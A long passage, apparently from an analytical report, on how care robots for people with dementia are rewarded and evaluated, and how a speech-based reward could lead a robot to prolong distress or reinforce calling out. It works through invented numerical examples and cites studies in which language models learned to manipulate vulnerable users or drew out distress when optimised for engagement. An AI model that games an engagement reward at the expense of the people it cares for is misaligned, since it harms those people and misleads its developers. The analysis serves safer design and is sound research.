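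However, researchers chose the probabilities for how the simulated patient reacts to comfort, and the software is given the patient's exact state as it learns. A robot in a lounge would have to work out whether a woman was upset before the emotion term could affect its reward. If it mistook her anxiety for a neutral mood, it would earn 6 points instead of 2 for a relevant reply to a difficult prompt.

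### A reward that leaves speech out

Designers can leave speech out of the measure of success. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025), Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues simulated a robot that helps someone with dementia through everyday tasks, such as picking three items from a shopping list. The robot loses 5 points whenever the person is angry, and 1 point each for forgetfulness, confusion and disengagement. It gains 50 points when the person completes a step and 20 more when they complete the whole task. It also loses 1 point for giving encouragement, 3 for a hint and 5 for a direct instruction, because the researchers wanted it to let people do as much as possible for themselves.

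The robot also loses a point for every step of the interaction, so the reward favours shorter exchanges. The two designs from Yuan's group treat repeated questions in opposite ways. In one, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, played the person with dementia. Its instructions gave repetitive questions as an example of forgetful behaviour, for which the robot loses a point. In the other, the 2021 simulation, a repeated question gave the robot a chance to earn points by asking another question.

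This reward would be hard to transfer to a companion robot. Shopping has an end, and the software can check whether the right soup is in the basket, but a chat about a daughter's job has no steps to complete. Silence can still count against an interaction, because the instructions for GPT-4o also listed becoming quiet as a sign of disengagement. A reward based on the person's states also depends on the robot recognizing them correctly. In one simulated exchange, the person asked what to do next because the task was unclear, and the robot mistook the question for forgetfulness.

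This design, like the two earlier ones for dementia, has run only in simulation. Of the four reward functions with published values, only VITA's has guided a robot in conversation with real people, and those people did not have dementia.

### Judging a robot by how much people say

Outside the simulations, the amount of speech has influenced how robots are assessed more than how they are trained. *Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare two versions of Ryan, a companion robot with an animated face. Ten residents of a senior living facility in Colorado, all with suspected or diagnosed early-stage dementia and signs of depression, talked with Ryan six times over three weeks. In half of the sessions, Ryan used an "empathic" mode, in which it smiled when the resident smiled and chose its replies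 according to the resident's facial expression and the emotional tone of the words. In the other sessions, it showed no expressions and followed a script regardless of how the resident felt.

The researchers measured engagement by the number of words in each reply. Residents averaged 4.11 words with the empathic Ryan and 3.71 with the other version, a statistically significant difference (p = .001). But the two measures of emotion, facial expression (p = .446) and the tone of what people said (p = .958), did not differ significantly. Residents also rated their mood before and after each session by choosing a face on a scale from 0 to 10. The median rose from 7 to 9 across the sessions, regardless of which version they had talked to.

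Abdollahi and colleagues conclude from the word counts and an exit survey that people found the empathic Ryan more engaging and likeable. The survey and comments from residents who liked Ryan's smile give some support for this. The word counts add very little, because the difference is less than half a word per reply and may come partly from the questions. When the empathic Ryan could detect no clear emotion, it asked things like "What makes you feel this way?", which invites a longer answer than many scripted questions do.

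The count also depended on how the robot handled pauses. Ryan's speech recognition often treated a long pause as the end of what the person was saying, so it interrupted people who spoke slowly. One resident, aged 93 and with the lowest cognitive score in the group, asked for a chance to finish what she was saying. Because a speech measure leaves out words that interruptions prevent, it can underestimate how much a person with dementia wants to talk, as well as overestimate how much she enjoys talking.

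Researchers have judged other dementia robots similarly. A scoping review, *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, describes a robot, Eva, that held simple conversations by itself and relied on a human operator for harder ones. When its designers added conversational strategies, people with dementia had more sustained conversations, and the designers recommended such strategies for future robots. In their simulation, Zhao and colleagues reported the reward but also counted how many conversations lasted at least 40 steps, and treated longer ones as a sign of better policies.

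Other evaluations measure more than talk, and their results can conflict. *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* compares three devices, and people with dementia responded well to all of them in conversation. They looked at the smart speaker for less time than the other two devices but showed positive emotion for longer while using it. The researchers suspect a novelty effect, since everyone tried the speaker first. Whatever the reason, the choice of most engaging device would depend on whether engagement was judged by gaze or by pleasure.

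### What longer answers meant in the Co-STAR study

The most detailed evidence on how people with dementia talk to a robot comes from *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy* (2026). Akinrintoyo and Salomons placed a robot called Co-STAR in the homes of eight people with dementia for a week each. Cognitive stimulation therapy uses conversation and themed activities to keep people thinking and talking. Co-STAR led sessions of about half an hour in which people named celebrities, completed proverbs or said what several pictures had in common. During the sessions, it also asked them about their own lives.

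The eight people completed 31 sessions, and the researchers could analyse 27 of them. The researchers measured the length of each response in words and seconds, the speed of speech, and how long people took to start speaking. They also counted responses in which people spoke about themselves, used positive emotional language, hesitated, or said something like "I can't remember", which they call a cognitive breakdown. They did not record video, and none of their measures was designed to detect distress.

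Three of their comparisons show how much results can differ between these measures. The figures for people who completed few or many sessions come only from each person's first session.

| Comparison | Seconds per response | Responses with positive language | Responses with a retrieval breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions v. general ones | 17.3 v. 10.1 | 29.3% v. 13.5% | 5.7% v. 3.2% (not significant) |
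| Living alone v. living with family | 16.8 v. 9.1 | 20.3% v. 17.4% (not significant) | 8.8% v. 3.2% |
| Three or fewer sessions v. more than three | 18.2 v. 9.8 (p = 0.060) | 21.5% v. 14.7% | 4.6% v. 5.7% (not significant) |

People spoke about 70 per cent longer when Co-STAR asked what they used to do for work than when it asked what curtains and lamps have in common. They also sounded more positive and referred to themselves in 68 per cent of responses, compared with 29 per cent. They spoke a little more slowly, but did not hesitate significantly more. By most of these measures, people seem to have found the personal questions more interesting, so a robot that judged interest by speaking time would have been right in this case.

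People who lived alone also gave much longer responses than people who lived with family, but they had nearly three times the rate of retrieval breakdowns and corrected themselves more than three times as often. They did not use significantly more positive language. Akinrintoyo and Salomons suggest that people who live alone may have fewer chances to talk and may benefit from robots that encourage long stories, but that the conversation may also have taken them more effort. In the shared households, relatives sometimes interrupted sessions, which could have shortened the responses. If speaking time were the only measure, the sessions with people who lived alone would be rated highly successful, without accounting for their effort or for the interruptions in the other households.

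The result hardest to reconcile with a speech measure comes from the people who completed few sessions. The four people who completed three or fewer spoke for an average of 18.2 seconds per response in their first session, compared with 9.8 seconds for the four who completed more. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that longer answers predict dropping out, but there was no sign that the people who did fewer sessions had spoken less at the start. They took longer to begin speaking (2.7 seconds against 1.6), hesitated more often and spoke more slowly. They also used more positive language, so positive language was no better than answer length at predicting further sessions.

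The study uses "engagement" for both how much people said in a session and how many sessions they completed, but these turned out to be different things. A designer who wanted people to come back would have learned more from the pauses before their answers than from the length of the answers.

These findings come from eight people. Although the statistical tests compared a large number of responses, each group had only four people, so one talkative person could shift a group's average considerably. Georgia, for example, lived alone and completed one session, so anything unusual about the way she talked would affect two of the comparisons. Participants may also have completed fewer sessions in a single week for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as illness or visitors.

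### Reasons to count speech anyway

Silence can be a symptom of dementia or depression. Abdollahi and colleagues list apathy, social withdrawal and loss of interest in activities among the common symptoms of both. One user of the robot Ryan, a man of 93, had stopped going to meals in the dining room. A staff member reported that after the study he smiled and laughed again and took part in the community. This is one person's impression, and nobody can know how much the robot contributed, but staff would have been right to welcome any increase in his talking.

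These therapies are also meant to get people talking. Akinrintoyo and Salomons explain that conversation exercises memory and language, connects people with others and lets them express who they are, and that cognitive stimulation therapy has improved thinking, communication and quality of life in people with mild to moderate dementia. If a robot delivered the therapy and no one spoke, the therapy would not be working as intended. Shorter answers were also informative in their study. People averaged 18.8 words per response in the first 15 minutes of a session and 14.7 in the last 15, which the researchers think may reflect tiredness, and they suggest shorter, more frequent sessions.

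A reward based only on mood could give a robot little incentive to start a conversation. Without the response term in Zhao and colleagues' formula, the robot would get 3 points per turn for a calm and unconfused patient while doing nothing, even if that patient had been sitting alone for hours. The response term adds an incentive to start talking, which relatives would want if they hope a robot will draw out a withdrawn parent.

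Recording speech is also less intrusive than some of the alternatives. VITA needs a camera pointed at the person's face to calculate the other half of its reward. Co-STAR processed its audio on a small computer in the home and sent nothing to outside companies, which is easier to accept in a living room than continuous filming.

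## How a robot rewarded for speech can learn to prolong distress

A robot rewarded for each second of speech can get a higher reward for upsetting people than for calming them, if upset people then talk more than calm ones. The probabilities and speaking times in the examples are invented, because nobody has measured them in people with dementia. The reward values come from published designs.

### When distressed talk earns more

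The woman waiting for her daughter has just asked again when she is coming. The robot can give a calming reply ("She'll be here at four, and everything is ready") or ask about the worry ("Are you afraid something has happened to her?"). Afterwards she will be engaged, distressed or quiet. The expected amount of speech is the chance of each state, multiplied by how long she usually talks in it, and added up:

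expected speech = P(engaged) × T(engaged) + P(distressed) × T(distressed) + P(quiet) × T(quiet)

| State after the reply | Usual speech | Chance after the calming reply | Chance after the question about the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 20 seconds | 30% | 25% |
| Distressed | 40 seconds | 10% | 35% |
| Quiet | 2 seconds | 60% | 40% |

The calming reply produces an average of 6 + 4 + 1.2 = 11.2 seconds of speech, and the question produces 5 + 14 + 0.8 = 19.8 seconds. A robot with this reward therefore learns to ask about the worry, even though doing so makes distress three and a half times as likely.

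In general, the more upsetting reply wins when

rise in P(distressed) × [T(distressed) − T(quiet)] > fall in P(engaged) × [T(engaged) − T(quiet)]

Here the left side is 0.25 × 38 = 9.5 and the right side is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. With everything else unchanged, the question would still get more reward than the calming reply if distressed talk lasted only 6 seconds instead of 40. The calming reply gets less because it usually works, and the robot gets almost no reward when the woman is calm and quiet.

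A pleasant topic could solve the problem if it worked nearly every time. Suppose the robot asks about her garden instead, and this leaves her engaged 60 per cent of the time, distressed 10 per cent and quiet 30 per cent. The robot would get an average of 16.6 seconds of speech, still less than it gets by asking about the worry. If the garden engaged her 90 per cent of the time, with the rest split evenly between distress and quiet, the average would be 20.1 seconds and the robot would learn to talk about gardens.

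### When the reward also counts emotion and confusion

Zhao and colleagues' reward for a simulated reminiscence robot adds points for the patient's reply, emotion and freedom from confusion. Suppose the robot asks about a photograph and an anxious, confused patient says "But is she coming?" The reply is irrelevant to the photograph, and its score depends on what the software recognises.

| How the software reads the patient | Score after an easy prompt | Score after a difficult prompt |
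|---|---|---|
| Upset and confused | −5.2 | −3.75 |
| Upset, not confused | −0.7 | +0.75 |
| Neutral, confused | −1.2 | +0.25 |
| Neutral, not confused | +3.3 | +4.75 |

A silent patient who is in a neutral mood and not confused scores +1. An anxious reply scores lower than this if the software recognises either the patient's distress or her confusion, but higher if it misses both.

Suppose the software detects both signs in a share *p* of such turns and misses both in the rest. After an easy prompt, the average score is −5.2*p* + 3.3(1 − *p*), or 3.3 − 8.5*p*, which is more than 1 when *p* is below about 27 per cent. After a difficult prompt, the threshold is about 44 per cent. The emotion and confusion terms therefore protect the patient from this error if recognition works reasonably well.

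Someone who is anxious but clear-headed is harder to protect, because her emotion is the only sign of distress. For her anxious talk to score lower than calm silence, the software would have to recognise that emotion in about 58 per cent of turns after an easy prompt and 94 per cent after a difficult one.

Misreading a patient also changes what the robot says next. Under the fixed policy that Zhao and colleagues gave to GPT-5, the robot explains its question when a patient is upset, confused and off the subject. If GPT-5 judges the same patient to be neutral and unconfused, the robot gives her another easy prompt instead. In the researchers' demonstration, GPT-5 sometimes made the more cautious mistake of judging patients confused when they merely had nothing to add.

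### The penalty for stopping early

Zhao and colleagues' 200-point penalty for an early end outweighs any number of bad rounds, because later rewards count for less. Fifty rounds of anxious, irrelevant talk, all correctly recognised, come to

−5.2 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.95) ≈ −96

which is less than half the penalty.

The simulation does not let the robot act on this comparison. Its simulated patient comes from *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), where a session can end early only if the patient asks to stop. After two consecutive rounds of confusion or negative emotion, the robot must let her choose whether to stop, continue, or change to another photograph or piece of music. The robot cannot learn to withhold this choice, so it can lower the risk of the penalty only by preventing two bad rounds in a row. Yuan and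 colleagues also adjusted the learning rule so that the effects of her choice count towards the action that came before it. In this setting, the penalty gives the robot an incentive to comfort her.

The rule also depends on the software recognising distress or confusion. If it detected these in 90 per cent of bad rounds, it would offer the choice after two or three rounds on average. At 27 per cent, it would take about 17. Both figures assume that each miss is independent of the last. In practice, software that misses a person's anxiety once may well keep missing it, and she might never get the choice. A designer who copied the 200-point penalty but left out the forced choice would have a worse problem, because the robot would then have a strong incentive to keep a distressed person in the session.

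### Why single-question episodes hide the problem

In *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia*, the robot earned points when someone who had repeated a question responded to the robot's follow-up question. Each training episode began with the repeated question and ended with the response, so the learning algorithm had no information about whether the person asked again. The researchers recognised that a real conversation could continue, but started with the simplest case.

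One of the simulated users has moderate dementia and medium engagement. When the robot asks this user a moderately difficult follow-up question, the user gives a relevant reply half the time, an irrelevant reply a quarter of the time, and no reply the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.025. An easy question averages 0.667 and a difficult one 0.7, so the robot learned to always ask the moderate one.

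In a continuing conversation with the same reward, every repetition would give the robot another chance to earn points. Five repeated questions would be worth about 5.1 points and ten would be worth 10.25. The researchers wanted follow-up questions to distract people from repeating themselves, but a robot whose user stopped after five questions would earn half as much as one whose user asked ten. With discounting, if each question counted for 5 per cent less than the one before, the totals would be 4.6 and 8.2, so the robot would still earn more when the user kept repeating the question.

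The length of the episode can also change which question the robot prefers. Suppose the moderate question leads to five repetitions in an afternoon and the easy one to ten. A robot trained on single questions would still choose the moderate one, which earns 1.025 points each time, compared with 0.667 for the easy one. A robot trained on whole afternoons would choose the easy one, because it would earn 6.7 points in total, compared with 5.1 for the moderate one.

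This incentive applies to people who usually answer. The simulated users with severe dementia said nothing in response to most follow-up questions, and the robot learned to ask such questions as rarely as the rules allowed. A designer of a continuing version could also reward the conversation that replaces the repeated questions, and this might remove the advantage of more repetition.

### Distress can end a conversation

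A robot that upsets someone may get less speech from her in the end, because she might turn away or a carer might hear her and take over. Suppose the conversation with the woman waiting for her daughter would otherwise bring another 300 seconds of speech. Asking about the worry brings 8.6 more seconds now than the calming reply, but makes distress 25 percentage points more likely. If distress ends the conversation with probability *h*, asking reduces expected future speech by 0.25 × *h* × 300 seconds. This loss exceeds the 8.6-second gain when *h* is above about 11 per cent.

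The chance that an upset person will walk away is a serious objection to the idea that a robot rewarded for speech can learn to prolong distress. If someone leaves even one upsetting conversation in eight, a robot whose reward includes future speech would learn to give that person the calming reply. The objection is weaker for a resident who cannot get out of her chair without help, or who is too anxious to stop asking. If her anxiety also lasts into later turns, it adds to the speech the robot is rewarded for. A robot trained on single replies would not take the lost conversation into account.

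The published simulations assume that distress makes people less responsive. Yuan and colleagues' simulated patient gives fewer relevant replies when she is upset or confused. They tried a second reward that gave 10 points for a relevant reply to a difficult prompt. If the software correctly recognised the patient as upset and confused, such a reply would score 10 − 3 − 2.5 = 4.5, well above the 1 point for calm silence. The robot still learned to comfort upset patients, probably because comforted patients gave more relevant replies afterwards. That result is encouraging for people who withdraw when they are upset, but it is little evidence about people who talk more.

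### How quickly a robot could learn it

One person may not provide enough conversation for a robot to learn from. In the repeated-question simulation, the robot needed up to 30 rounds of training with 150 episodes each, or 4,500 repeated questions, to settle on a policy. At the median of five episodes a day in the carers' website records, collecting that many would take about two and a half years.

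The robot needs far fewer tries to choose between just two replies. With the invented probabilities and speaking times, after about 16 tries of each reply, its averages for the calming reply and the question about the worry would be in the right order about 95 per cent of the time. A woman who repeats her question eleven times an hour would provide 32 tries in about three hours. Real speaking times would vary more than the invented ones, and her mood would change during the day, so the robot would need more tries.

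VITA, the workplace coach, had about as much data, with 32 turns per employee on top of its earlier training. Between the second and fourth weeks, the median of Spitale and colleagues' measure of speech duration rose from 13.81 to 18.23, though the robot's learning may not explain all of the rise.

A company could also train one robot policy on conversations pooled from many people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on approval ratings from simulated users who talked about personal problems. Some users gave high ratings when the model encouraged them in harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them, while responding appropriately to most of the others.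 The model was rewarded for approval rather than speech, but the experiment shows that a shared policy can learn a harmful response to a small group. A robot policy trained on pooled speech might similarly learn to treat anxious, repetitive speakers differently from everyone else.

A stronger reason to doubt that the problem is common today is that most current care robots do not learn during use. However, researchers do use reinforcement learning to train dementia-care dialogue in advance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a caregiver agent on conversations with a simulated patient, mainly so that students of caregiving could practise with it. They rewarded it for reducing the patient's distress and resistance, not for the amount of talk. A robot trained in advance with a speech reward could prolong distress even if it learned nothing after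 delivery.

### Choosing prompts and versions by talk time

A company could also end up favouring upsetting replies when it compares versions of a robot. Suppose it tests two sets of instructions for the robot's language model. Version A has the robot reassure a worried person and say no more, while version B has it ask about the worry. The company keeps whichever version residents talk to for longer.

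The result could depend on a minority of conversations. Suppose residents are worried in a fifth of exchanges. In these, they talk for 11.2 seconds with version A and 19.8 with version B, as in the first example. In the other exchanges, they slightly prefer version A, and talk for 18 seconds with it and 17 with version B. The overall average is 16.6 seconds for A and 17.6 for B. The company would choose version B, although contented residents talk less with it and worried residents are more often distressed.

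Selection of this kind works on a large scale with ordinary users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model to predict whether a user would keep talking. They had the chatbot write several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score, without changing the chatbot's own weights. In live tests this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer. More users also came back, which suggests that many liked the result, but the researchers did not measure distress.

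Whether a robot learns to prolong conversations or end them too soon depends on what its developers reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a company trained a chatbot to receive more "love" reactions, which users tend to give at the end of a conversation. The chatbot then said "bye" up to four times as often, including to users who had given no sign of wanting to leave, and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

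Repeated selection can also restore the long-term incentive that single-question training hides. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward now but raises it in the next round. An agent trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and simple learning algorithms behaved as expected. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents could then learn to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed.

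*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a related argument about recommender systems that pick one item at a time by its predicted effect on a long-term measure. Under mild assumptions, repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system makes it behave the same way as one trained to plan ahead. A care robot that chose each reply by how much talk it was likely to produce over a week, and was retrained every month, could therefore end up encouraging repetition.

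The closest evidence that selecting for talk increases distress comes from a mental health chatbot called Ash. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, continued 1,500 real conversations with simulated users. At each turn, language models wrote four candidate replies, and the software chose the one that it predicted would draw the longest messages from the user. Compared with choosing at random, this had the following effects:

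| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words per user message | +3.2 |
| Messages expressing general distress | +2.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 15.6% |
| Messages expressing a specific negative emotion | +2.6 points, from 12.7% |
| Messages showing worry, rumination or similar patterns | +1.2 points, from 12.6% |
| Messages expressing a positive emotion | +0.1 points, from 4.8% |

Distress may have increased partly because longer messages give people more room to mention it. But they also give people more room to express positive emotion, which hardly changed. When Zhu and colleagues instead selected for a combination of 26 signals, including insight, appreciation and returning to the app, distress stayed about the same.

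Selecting replies that users would agree with reduced expressions of distress by 2.9 points, but users also wrote less. The researchers concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

Among simulated users of a mental health app, the length-only version also slightly lowered the predicted chance that users would return, which fits the objection that distress drives people away. People with dementia might respond differently, and a care home resident may have to wait for staff to take the robot away, whereas an app user can stop opening the app. Zhu and colleagues did not test the length-only version on real users because they considered it too risky for vulnerable people.

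## How a robot's attention can keep a person calling out

If a robot answers a woman every time she calls out, its answers may reinforce her calling. This could happen even with a scripted robot that does not learn from reward.

The woman doesn't have to remember the earlier answers, either. Von Gunten and colleagues point out that many people with brain damage can still acquire habits, because the deeper brain structures that support this kind of learning may be unimpaired. A resident might learn that calling brings company without being able to recall any time it did.

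### How a functional analysis works

Observing a ward can show that attention follows calling out, but not that it keeps the person calling. Staff also rush to residents who fall, and this presumably doesn't make falls more frequent. A functional analysis tests the effect of attention by experiment. The researcher changes what happens after the behaviour and counts how often the behaviour occurs, usually in short sessions that alternate between four conditions.

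| Condition | What the researcher does | What frequent calling suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Stays nearby but looks busy, and speaks to the person briefly after each call | Attention reinforces the calling |
| Alone | Leaves the person by herself and observes from out of sight | The sound itself is stimulating, since nobody responds to it |
| Demand | Asks her to do a task, such as washing her hands, and lets her pause after each call | Calling gets her out of unwelcome tasks |
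| Control | Offers company and pleasant things freely and asks nothing of her | Something else is behind the calling, such as pain |

If a resident calls out 12 times in 10 minutes in the attention condition, 3 times alone, 4 times under demand and 2 times in the control condition, attention is the most likely reinforcer. If she calls out about 10 times in every condition, the result is inconclusive. She may be in pain throughout, she may not notice that the conditions differ, or the researcher's attention may not be the kind she wants.

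Even a clear result leaves open why she wants attention. She may be lonely or frightened, and company would help with either.

Some clinicians use "functional analysis" more broadly, for any attempt to work out the meaning or purpose of a person's behaviour. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about non-pharmacological interventions* summarises a 2012 review of this broader approach in dementia. In 14 of the review's 18 trials, functional analysis was one part of a larger care programme, so the reviewers could not tell what it contributed.

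### Experiments with one or two people

In *Functional Assessment and Noncontingent Reinforcement in the Treatment of Disruptive Vocalization*, Buchanan and Fisher (2002) ran functional analyses with two older people with dementia in their usual surroundings. They found that both people's vocalisations were sensitive to attention. For one of them, the sounds also seemed to provide sensory stimulation. The researchers then provided music and attention whether or not the person had vocalised, and the disruptive vocalisations decreased.

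Craig (2016), in *Descriptive assessment and functional analysis of problem behaviour among individuals with dementia*, found a similar result in two people who swore and spoke about their delusions. Observation suggested that staff attention was reinforcing this speech, and functional analyses confirmed it.

Some people call out for something other than attention. Locke and Mudford (2010), in *Using Music to Decrease Disruptive Vocalizations in a Man With Dementia*, studied a man of 68 in a secure dementia unit who chanted and made speech-like sounds. He did this less when music was played to him through headphones. Tests that included an "alone" condition suggested that he chanted for the sound itself and that the music gave him something else to listen to. A robot's replies would probably do little to encourage such a man, although the robot might log his chanting as conversation.

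Baker, Hanley and Mathews (2006), in *Staff-Administered Functional Analysis and Treatment of Aggression by an Elder with Dementia*, give an example of behavior reinforced by escape. They taught nursing home staff to run the analysis with one person who became aggressive during bathroom routines. The routine stopped when the person became aggressive, which reinforced the aggression. When staff gave breaks regardless of aggression, the aggression fell to almost nothing. Answering such a person with more conversation would not give them the break that reinforces the behavior.

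These four experiments involved six people, one of whom was aggressive rather than vocal. Researchers may also have picked people whose behaviour already seemed to depend on attention, and successful treatments are more likely to be published. The experiments are good evidence that attention can maintain disruptive speech in some people with dementia, but they can't be used to estimate how many of a care home's residents call out for this reason.

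Observational studies disagree about whether calling brings attention. Leon and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive assessment of inappropriate vocalizations emitted by persons diagnosed with dementia*, compared how likely various events were just before and after a vocalisation with how likely they were in general. Attention was likely to follow vocalisations for every participant. Leon and colleagues call earlier functional analyses in dementia inconclusive, and suggest that researchers may not have reproduced the triggers and responses people meet in everyday life.

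In *A methodology for evaluating the relationship between staff attention and disruptive behavior*, Van Camp, Lerman and colleagues (2005) observed four nursing home residents with dementia and found that staff gave them little attention overall. For three of them, disruptive behaviour made no difference to how much attention they received. Staff were somewhat more likely to withdraw attention from the fourth when that resident was disruptive. If this is typical, staff attention can't be what keeps most residents calling.

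If a resident's calls rarely changed what the staff did, a robot beside her that answered every time would be unusual.

### The loop between caller and robot

The effects on the person and on the robot could feed each other in six steps, for which the evidence varies a great deal.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The person calls out. | Researchers have measured this many times. |
| The robot answers at once. | Existing robots answer repeated questions. Tomori does so in private homes. |
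| She finds the robot's attention rewarding. | The experiments above tested human attention, in a few people. For a robot's attention this is an inference. |
| She calls more often. | Functional analyses show this with human attention over short sessions. With a robot over weeks, it is an inference. |
| The robot's reward rises. | This follows by arithmetic if the reward counts speech. |
| The robot learns to reply in ways that bring more calls. | This is an inference from how learning algorithms work. |

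Suppose a resident calls out 15 times an hour for about 40 seconds each time, the average in the study of 68 residents with severe cognitive impairment. If a robot's answers made her call out a fifth more often each week, after four weeks she would be calling out about 31 times an hour, for a total of nearly 21 minutes. The robot's reward would have doubled without any change in its policy, and its developers might think she was growing fond of it.

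The last step is the hardest for a learning robot, because habits build up slowly. With γ, the weight on future rewards, at 0.95 per turn, a call that comes 100 turns after a reply counts for only 0.6 per cent of its value when the robot evaluates that reply. The algorithm would give almost no weight to an effect that took days to appear. A company that compared two versions of the robot by weekly talk time would detect it much more easily.

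The loop doesn't depend on the last step, however, because a robot that already answers every call only has to keep doing so. Whether she would call more often matters more, since a good answer might settle her and give her less reason to call.

### Calling out as a request for help

If attention reinforces calling, withholding it may reduce the calling. Behaviour therapists call this extinction, and often combine it with attention for quiet or pleasant behaviour. According to von Gunten and colleagues, the evidence for ignoring vocalisations and rewarding other behaviour consists of anecdotal reports on a handful of patients. One of the patients who improved had brain damage from lack of oxygen, not dementia. Staff also tend to apply such schemes inconsistently, which can make the calling worse, because a resident who gets an answer only after the tenth call may learn to call ten times.

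A more serious objection to ignoring the calls is that the person may need something. People call out because of pain, thirst, hunger or a cold room, and staff may overlook or ignore these causes. In one study that von Gunten and colleagues cite, doctors prescribed painkillers less often to nursing home residents who made disruptive sounds than to those who did not. If extinction stopped the calls, the cause, such as a broken hip, would remain, and staff would lose the main clue that the person needed treatment.

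In *Nonpharmacologic Interventions for Inappropriate Behaviors in Dementia*, Cohen-Mansfield, who developed the unmet needs model, argues that a drug that stops a behaviour may hide the need behind it. Someone who already struggles to communicate also loses one of her remaining ways to express that need. The same reasoning applies to a robot that learns or is instructed not to respond to repeated calls.

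Cohen-Mansfield allows for learning as an explanation, and writes that staff reinforce many problem behaviours by giving attention when they occur. A person can have a real need and also have learned how to meet it. A lonely resident calls out, somebody comes, she feels less lonely, and she calls again the next time. Calling her "attention-seeking" is accurate in a way, but it makes a reasonable response to loneliness sound like a fault.

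Some evidence suggests that talking to robots can also calm people. Yamazaki, Kase and colleagues (2020) report in *Anxiety Reduction Through Close Communication with Robotic Media in Dementia Patients* that anxiety decreased in people with dementia who communicated closely with human-like robots. They caution that the benefit may depend on the type of dementia, the user's personality and how far the dialogue is personalised. Earlier case studies had found an increase in sociable behaviour.

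This finding weighs against any rule that a robot should keep quiet when someone is anxious. It doesn't show whether the robot's answers would increase calling, because the two effects happen over different periods. Each conversation may leave a person less anxious, and because relief is a powerful reinforcer, the person may then start more conversations. To test for both effects, researchers would have to measure anxiety after the conversation and count calls over the following weeks, including times when the robot was switched off.

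### Attention on a schedule

Carers can give attention without making the person call for it. In noncontingent reinforcement, as *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* explains, they provide something known to reinforce a behaviour, whether or not the behaviour has occurred. They may provide it at fixed or varying intervals, or continuously. When the reinforcer is attention, this is called noncontingent attention, which was part of what Buchanan and Fisher used.

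Another case study involved three older people in personal care homes. Staff made eye contact and spoke warmly to each resident for up to a minute every 20 minutes from morning to early evening, and later lengthened the interval to 30 minutes. Disruptive behaviour decreased, and the visits took staff at most three minutes an hour for each resident.

Regular visits resolve part of the dispute about ignoring people who call out. They give residents more company, which would help if loneliness causes the calling, and they stop attention from depending on the calling, which would help if attention has reinforced it. Carers don't need to know which explanation is right. Somebody still has to look for other causes, such as a urinary infection, because visits every 20 minutes won't treat those.

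Larger studies also support giving company freely, although their authors did not set out to test reinforcement. Cohen-Mansfield reports that half an hour of one-to-one contact a day for ten days reduced verbally disruptive behaviour by 54 per cent among 41 nursing home residents. Von Gunten and colleagues give slightly different figures, apparently for the same trial:

| Condition | Fall in disruptive vocalisation |
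|---|---|
| Social interaction | 56% |
| Video of a family member | 46% |
| Music | 31% |
| No intervention | 16% |

The figures cover only the sessions, when a resident who was chatting had less time to scream, so they don't show that residents were quieter for the rest of the day. A speech timer would have measured the benefit poorly, because a resident who stopped screaming and started chatting could have produced as many seconds of sound as before.

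The video result matters for robots because nobody was in the room to respond. Cohen-Mansfield also describes simulated presence therapy, in which the person hears a recording of a relative's half of a telephone conversation, with pauses for replies. Two studies found it helped. In an Australian trial included in Ahmed and colleagues' review, 15-minute recordings of this kind reduced disruptive vocalisation, but recordings of the person's favourite music did not. The comparison recording was a reading from a gardening text.

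These recordings are a simple version of a conversational robot. They start when a carer presses a button and play the same way whatever the person says, so calling out doesn't get her any more attention. The results suggest that a machine's voice can supply some of what people want from company. That is encouraging for robot designers, but it also makes it more plausible that a robot's attention could reinforce calling out if it came only after she called.

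A robot that speaks only when spoken to links its attention to calling as strongly as possible. If a resident calls 15 times an hour and the robot answers each time, all 15 conversations begin with a call. If the robot also starts a conversation every ten minutes, 6 of 21 conversations begin without a call. If her calls then fell to 5 an hour, 6 of 11 would. The robot could still answer every call, which is much safer than ignoring her. It is less clear how well this method works when calling still brings attention.

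A robot's scheduled conversations can coincide with calling out. Someone who calls out for ten minutes in every hour would already be calling at the start of about one in six of these conversations, and might connect calling out with getting the robot's attention. The robot could wait for a quiet moment, but then someone too upset to stop would wait longest for company.

Even a robot rewarded for speech might learn to favour the schedule. Ten fewer calls of 40 seconds would mean 400 fewer seconds of speech an hour. Six conversations would make up for that if she spoke for about 67 seconds in each. The robot's chance of learning this would depend on how often it tried starting conversations with people who were sitting quietly.

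### Treatments for disruptive vocalisation

Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 23 randomised trials of non-drug treatments, involving 2,275 nursing home residents. Disruptive vocalisation decreased in 14 trials, did not change in seven and increased in two. The successful approaches included staff training, personalised bathing, multisensory stimulation and a protocol for recognising and treating pain. In one of the two trials where vocalisation increased, the treatment was a programme of live music and singing. The review is inconsistent about the other, describing foot massage as increasing vocalisation in one place and as having no effect in another.

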